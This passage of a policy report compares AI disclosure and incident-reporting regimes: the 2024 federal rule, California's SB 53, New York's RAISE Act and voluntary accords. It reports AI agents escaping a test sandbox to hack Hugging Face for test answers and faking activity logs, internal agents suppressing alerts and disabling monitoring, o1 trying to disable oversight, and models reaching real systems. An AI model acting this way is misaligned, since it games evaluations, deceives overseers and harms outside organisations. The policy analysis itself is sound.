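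Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in a little over a decade. The whole decline can't be attributed to disclosure, because Congress also tightened the air pollution laws in 1990 and no similar factories were exempt from reporting to serve as a comparison. Some of the reductions may not have been real. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked the companies' figures against government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the air had not improved as much as the reports implied.

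Drinking water is a better comparison. From the late 1990s, federal law made larger water suppliers mail their customers a yearly report on water quality, while many smaller ones were exempt from mailing it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers already had to meet legal limits, so the study doesn't show what publicity would achieve without enforceable standards.

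Both examples support publishing reports more than they support the 2024 rule's confidential reports. They also resemble AI only partly. Neighbours can compare pounds of a named chemical from year to year, but there is no such unit for a model's ability to help a terrorist. Customers don't want pollution, but some want a model that is good at finding software weaknesses, so a report of that danger could work as an advertisement. A report also can't lower a company's share price if its shares aren't publicly traded, though this may matter less if more developers list their shares, as Anthropic applied to do in October 2026.

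Companies that can choose what to tell investors tend to choose good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which public companies use to report important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. The paper recommends that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain which AI risks are important enough to report and add a specific item for AI incidents. The pollution inventory avoided much of this problem because the law named the chemicals and the quantity to report.

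### Confidential reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System shows what confidential reporting can do in better conditions. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers about mistakes and near misses. Its analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, remove the names, look for patterns and warn the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airports or manufacturers about hazards such as a confusing runway sign. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

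People have filed more than two million reports with the system. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, radar, training and collision warnings improved during the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also does not measure how often mistakes happen. The system is good evidence that confidential reports can reveal hazards, but it does not show how much they improve safety.

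Several advantages of NASA's aviation safety reporting system would be hard to reproduce for AI. NASA receives many accounts of similar events, has analysts who know the work, and passes its findings to an agency that can change the rules or ground an aircraft. Pilots usually write their own accounts of their mistakes and have a reason to be frank. The 2024 rule would have produced formal answers from a handful of companies, probably after their lawyers had edited them, and BIS would have both read the answers and been able to seek penalties for bad ones.

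Incident reports from AI developers come closest to the aviation model. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a collection of incidents can show which safeguards fail repeatedly, while a single strange event is easy to dismiss. He also notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when they knew it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Protection from punishment would make companies more open, but it would be much harder to justify for a large company that had ignored a known danger than for a pilot who misread a sign.

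A reporting deadline also helps little if the company is slow to notice the incident. An Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. As Hoefer recounts, the company detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October. The seven-day limit in the AI Incident Reporting Act runs from discovery, so the seven days would have started about two months after the event.

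### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, looks for lessons in older industries. Its clearest example is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But they emphasised doubt in public and paid for research that kept the question open. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only one line on the packet warning that smoking might be hazardous, and weak federal rules blocked stronger state ones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, agreeing to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

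The oil industry also knew more than it told the public. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

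Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose what they know, but that transparency alone is not enough because companies can still distort the evidence. The tobacco and ExxonMobil cases are stronger evidence against relying on disclosure than for it. Much of the tobacco research was public by 1954, and academic climate forecasts agreed with ExxonMobil's. Disclosing the companies' secret reports would have made the evidence harder to deny, but governments already had reasons to act and acted weakly or late.

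An example from the early internet supports the same conclusion. Researchers had described security weaknesses years before a student's experimental program exploited them in 1988. The program got out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected computers within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but many of the weaknesses remained.

These cases do not prove that AI companies will behave similarly, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that. They also chose industries where something had gone badly wrong. The successes they briefly describe are pesticides, building codes and seat belts, and in all three the government imposed substantive requirements as well as asking for information.

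### How the reports themselves can fail

A company's report can be misleading without containing anything false. The company might test an early version of a model, allow few attempts at each task, or stop before it finds the best way to draw out a dangerous skill. Some companies do report uncomfortable results, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests that led it to expect a shutdown. But officials who see only the completed tests cannot tell what a company left out. A rule could require companies to list every relevant test they started, including those they abandoned, much as many medical researchers must register trials in advance.

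Another problem is that companies can give vague answers. A company could truthfully write "We follow leading security practices" and give BIS almost no information. When disclosure is voluntary, companies reveal little about some important subjects. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on their openness. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release. Officials can demand more detail, but they first need to know what is missing.

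The government needs skilled staff to assess the reports. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would send only 60 notices a year, which is a manageable volume. It is harder to find people who can recognise a badly designed virology test, because AI companies want to hire them too. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, has also called for a staff of 184. This would cost much more than collecting the forms, which suggests that the government bears the main cost of a good reporting scheme.

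Storing the reports in one place also creates a new target for spies, who would otherwise have to break into a dozen companies to learn how each protects its weights. Federal systems have a poor security record, and Bommasani and colleagues mention hacks that exposed millions of security clearances. Encryption helps, but the government could also collect less. Companies could keep the most sensitive details on their own premises and show them to officials on request. This would make theft harder, but BIS would have to send experts to read them.

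### Reports on automated AI research

Several 2026 proposals still rely on disclosure, but of new information about how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. Models now write code, run experiments and help choose what to try next. If they took over most of this work, each generation of models could help build the next one faster. The 2024 rule covered training runs and finished models. BIS could have added a question about automated research under the rule's broad final subject, but companies did not have to include this information in their quarterly notices unless asked.

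GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper whose authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper recommends that companies report how far they have automated their research, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. It also recommends placing auditors inside the companies, which goes beyond reporting.

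According to the paper, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The trend would interest officials, but the figure depends on how the company divides work into tasks and what it counts as "high-level" supervision. A rival could define both differently and report 10% or 50% for the same situation.

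In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose whether and how extensively they used their own technology to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta connected the proposal with the White House task force that was shaping the government's relationship with developers in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

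Americans for Responsible Innovation had described such a scheme in detail in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would apply to developers that had started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report each quarter and another within four business days of discovering a major change. The scheme is modeled on the SEC's system for public companies, which also combines quarterly reports with prompt notices of important events.

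To avoid vague answers, the August plan would have companies report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. A company's own estimate of how many researchers its models replace would only supplement these figures. A truthful disclosure alone would not lead to a penalty, but a knowingly false statement could.

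These are better questions than a general request to describe automation, though computing power can be a misleading measure here too. If a model used 0.1% of a company's computing power to choose the experiments that used the rest, its share would look trivial even though it was directing the research. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, lists metrics for recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) among the tools that do not yet exist. The first reports would therefore partly be a way to find out what is worth measuring. Americans for Responsible Innovation allows for this by putting broad categories in the statute and leaving the measurements to later rules.

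Fist and colleagues want most of this information to be public so that outside researchers can study it. They would leave the publication of technical measures of automation voluntary, and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management, serious incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Their case for openness is good, but a company that had made a breakthrough in automation would have the most reason not to publish. A mandatory confidential report with a public summary seems a better compromise, and the August plan would require such summaries for safety, evaluation and human oversight.

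Better data could help settle a dispute over whether AI progress has recently accelerated. Fist and colleagues report that in August 2026, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its recent models had sped up AI progress, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration.

Congress has considered narrower reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to provide confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. However, the bill also contains much broader regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that, without prompting, showed it could substantially speed up AI research.

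Other bills focus on disclosure to the public. In April, Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) described bipartisan legislation to make the largest developers publish information about how they train their models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would cover models with at least a billion parameters if they used more than 10^26 operations, had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or posed significant risks. It would exempt fully open-source models. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reported that senators proposed in September that the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

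Reports on automated research would be most valuable just before a sudden acceleration, when a fixed schedule would work worst. If AI made a year's progress in a month, three years' progress would pass between quarterly reports. A notice within four business days would reach officials much sooner. They would have no power to slow the work, but they could warn defenders, ask the company to wait, or ask Congress for a law.

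## Do state disclosure laws do the same job?

State disclosure laws do only part of the same job. The 2024 federal proposal would have required companies to tell officials what they planned to train and on what hardware. The state laws passed since then mainly require companies to publish how they manage risk and to report certain accidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the model for these laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over eleven months after Trump revoked E.O. 14110. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

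### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is covered. A company that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it with little computing power probably isn't, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

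The Act sets no lower computing threshold for biology models. A frontier model must also have broad training data and a general purpose, so a specialised model of proteins or DNA would fall outside the Act however much computing was used to train it.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue (including that of affiliated companies) above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would not count as large. It would still have to report incidents, but it could not be fined under the Act.

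A company does not have to tell California when it becomes a frontier developer. Officials have to work out from public information which companies the Act covers, but few companies publish their training compute.

### What companies must publish

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

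The framework has to cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the company's own use of its models. Developers simply explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California does not set the standards for doing so.

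SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. This goes a step beyond a reporting-only obligation, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years. The federal proposal was slower for released models, because BIS might not have received test results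 until months after release.

### What companies must tell the state

Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
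- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Apart from deception, all of these require actual harm. If foreign spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. Research on incident reporting often defines incidents more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that "could have caused harm". Earlier versions of SB 53 were also broader, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, one of several changes they made to answer the bill's opponents.

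Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are the closest thing in SB 53 to the quarterly federal notices, but they concern the dangers of models the company already uses, and a company that has made no assessment has no summary to send.

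Employees are another source of information. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The final amendments removed this protection for contractors. Several groups had asked BIS for a similar channel in 2024.

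Only the attorney general can seek the Act's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The bill originally allowed $10 million.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

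New York gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law, perhaps including rules on how detailed a framework must be. California legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions.

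New York's shorter deadline does not make many more events reportable. The definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* use California's wording for loss of control and deception, so a near miss would often go unreported in New York too.

Illinois has a similar framework, also inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Plans and hardware, or releases and accidents

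| | Federal proposal, 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A large training run or computing cluster, including one planned for the next six months | A model's release, an incident, or an assessment of risk from internal use |
| Before or after training | Both | Usually after |
| Public or confidential | Confidential | Frameworks and model reports are public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential |
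| Security of weights | Detailed answers to BIS's questions | A published description of security practices. Theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Computing clusters | Reportable above the speed and networking thresholds | No duty to report |
| Incidents | No separate deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger (72 hours in New York) |
| Follow-up questions | BIS could demand answers | The Act gives Cal OES no such power |
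| Penalties | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Receiving agency | BIS | Cal OES (an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York) |

The main difference is when officials hear about a model. In the earlier example of a training run planned for August, BIS would have received a notice in April. Under SB 53, the company might not have to mention the model in any document until the report on its release. Cal OES might hear of it sooner through an internal-use summary, but only if the company had assessed the risk. The state also would not learn about a new data centre that let the company train much larger models.

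California officials also have less power to investigate. BIS could have sent an incomplete answer back to the company or issued a subpoena, whereas Cal OES receives reports through an online portal and reviews them. The advantage of California's approach is that much of the information is public.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages. They attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

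*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Politico's reporting that the agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Mission Local reported that a METR investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and that 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July. A spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

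California received no mandatory incident report. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. He said the public knew about it, and about similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

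The agents had broken into another company and reached its production systems, but nobody had died or been injured, and no one put the damage near $1 billion. That rules out most of the Act's definition of an incident, though the part on deception is less clear. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which was arguably reportable deception. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the Act leaves to interpretation.

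OpenAI's public statement came sooner than a report under the 15-day deadline might have. A broader duty that covered near misses would have been more useful before the attack. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the preceding weeks but had not managed to fix it in time. If companies had to report such incidents, Cal OES might have heard about the problem in time to ask what OpenAI was doing about it.

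Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not require a report on it.

### Would the federal proposal have worked better?

BIS would probably not have heard about the attack any sooner, because the proposed rule had no special deadline for accidents. If BIS had sent questions on 1 August, after the July notice, OpenAI's answers would have been due almost six weeks after its public announcement.

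But BIS could have demanded facts that OpenAI kept from outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked for important records with little success. BIS could have backed its questions with a subpoena and asked months earlier how OpenAI isolated its models during tests.

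Publication alerted another developer, which a confidential report to federal or state officials would not have guaranteed. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted her company to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, after a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would not have started that search unless officials had passed on a warning.

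Guru added that one of the Anthropic models involved was not a frontier model, and she questioned whether the computing threshold was still right. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

### OpenAI's proposal and California's lawsuit

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

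The most important word in that proposal is "could". SB 53 already covers some incidents with unreleased models, since the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The July attack fell outside the law mainly because it had not caused enough harm. A definition based on what an agent could do to another company's systems would have covered the attack without making every computer fault reportable.

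California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and is asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonta considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

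OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

The claims that Boone describes rest on deception and public nuisance, not on SB 53, so California is relying on more general law to respond to the most serious known incident of SB 53's first year. Disclosure still matters to the case, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That behaviour looks closer to SB 53's definition of reportable deception than the July attack does, because it apparently did not occur in a test. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

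### Compliance in the first year

Little is known about how well companies have complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports, he said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

Seven months after the law took effect, Cal OES was also still preparing to handle reports. After the July incidents, it briefed developers on their obligations, and Snow said the state was establishing standard procedures for responding to reports.

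The Act requires Cal OES to produce yearly anonymised reports on incidents, beginning on 1 January 2027. If the first report contains no incidents, it will be hard to interpret, because companies may have had none, had only incidents outside the Act's definition, or failed to report incidents that met it.

Checking whether a company has published a framework is easier than checking whether it has followed it. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (February 2026) described an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, complained that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. The attorney general is not known to have brought any case under SB 53. If a company can defend itself by pointing to its own unclear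 wording, a vague framework gives it better legal protection than a precise one.

### Can California check what companies say?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that the state has few ways to verify what companies say they intend to do. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and whistleblowers can reveal lies. But it provides for no inspections, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. It also doesn't require companies to report auditable figures, which the August plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation would require.

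Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 as a source of evidence for later rules and also defend it as a "trust but verify" approach. Companies know the most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the results. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

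These recommendations concede much of the criticism, because they concern the "verify" part of the approach. The report's contributors also have ties to both sides. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The July attack is a difficult case for the evidence-building defence. It produced a lot of evidence, and OpenAI then asked for a stronger law. But that evidence came from Hugging Face, voluntary statements by AI companies, and investigators whom OpenAI had allowed in. SB 53 may yet produce useful evidence through its public model reports and the first incident summary, but so far the most important information has come from elsewhere.

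Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, because thousands of trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find. But an agent that breaks into another company without being told to is unusual enough to justify a report, and a definition limited to such cases would not overwhelm the office.

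State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July attack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same weakness because it keeps a high computing threshold.

### Could federal law override the states?

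Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state AI laws. As of 5 December 2026, it is not known to have passed a law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Mission Local reported in September that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law.

Congress dropped an earlier proposed ban on state AI regulation from a bill. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general then opposed another attempt to pass a ban, this time in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. Days later, Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it cannot repeal them.

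In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft national AI law, and the White House published its own policy framework two days later. AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026) describes federal pre-emption provisions meant to give developers more certainty.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule. From January, a developer covered by both laws will have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York and 15 days in California. SB 53 offers a partial solution by allowing Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that chose this option would violate SB 53 if it broke the federal rule. If Congress instead pre-empted the state laws without creating its own reporting duties, it would end the only broad US legal requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks from frontier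 models.

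## Does voluntary reporting do the work of a legal duty?

Congress has not replaced the federal reporting duty that ended in January 2025. Since then the government has relied on testing agreements with developers, an executive order that invites them to share new models early, and a pledge that six companies signed at the White House. Officials have also demanded incident reports without citing any law. These arrangements can give officials access to the models themselves, which the 2024 rule would not have done, but they provide no reliable way to get information from a company that prefers not to report.

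### Testing agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, before E.O. 14110 was revoked, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed the oldest of these agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, through its AI Safety Institute. The agreements set up a framework for NIST to receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let the government test their models too. None of these arrangements depended on the Defense Production Act, so revoking E.O. 14110 did not by itself end the 2024 agreements.

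The institute became CAISI in 2025. In September 2026 Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Federal documents since then use "SI" instead of "AI".

Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported on their own tests to BIS. An evaluator with access to the model can repeat a test, allow more attempts or try something the company never thought of, so a clean result from an evaluator is stronger evidence. But access to a model does not reveal who else holds its weights, how well the company guards them or what the company plans to train next, all of which BIS would have asked about. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide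 for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

### An executive order that invites companies to share models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Officials had become worried about models that were good at hacking, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

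1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
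4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Officials could therefore see a model more than 30 days before its public release.

Unlike a computing threshold, the benchmark would cover a model that hacks well but was trained with little computing power. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The trigger also depends on developers' cooperation, because they don't have to submit unreleased models. Officials could test a released model without asking, but attackers would already have access to it.

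The order became weaker before Trump signed it. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, and the White House postponed the signing after the industry complained of overregulation. Under the final text, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section to license models, but their powers under other laws are unaffected, so the wording is narrower than the explicit prohibition Washington Technology described.

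Agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and design the voluntary framework. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reported just before the deadline that the White House was still debating whether to be stricter with AI companies. No published framework is known, and the benchmark is secret by design, so it is unclear how many developers have taken part or whether the NSA has designated any model as covered. Funding may be one difficulty, because the order relies on existing budgets.

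The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it builds significant institutions and was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. TechTarget doubted that the review would stay voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for their contracts.

### Ten days later, export controls

Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, called Fable 5, on 9 June. A person close to the company said in a report carried by the Miami Herald that Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model and had received approval to deploy it. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued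 that it had to disable both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department used its authority to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This authority allowed it to stop a model, and it acted within ten days of an order that was carefully drafted not to create such a power.

Officials thought Anthropic had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough and could have avoided the export controls by engaging more deeply, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the new order. Yet the voluntary framework was not due for another seven weeks, so Anthropic had no settled procedure to follow. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that fast-moving technology and personality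 clashes had led the government to use a blunt instrument in haste.

The episode gives developers a reason to tell the government less. Anthropic had given officials early access and warned them about the model's abilities, and it still had to take the product offline. Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress, warned that developers might now keep more models in-house and be less inclined to discuss vulnerabilities with officials, according to another Fortune article (2026).

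### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

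At first the accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed on some in early December, after a meeting with the White House task force on AI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

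A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. It can also meet the December deadline before anything is audited, because it commits only to hiring an auditor by then and sets no date for finishing the audit. That deadline falls a month before the company's minimum standards are due, and the company sets those standards itself. None of the dated commitments includes a promise to share the auditor's findings with the government or the public. An audit could still reveal more than a self-written report if the auditor gets free access and the company acts on the results, but the accord leaves both to the company.

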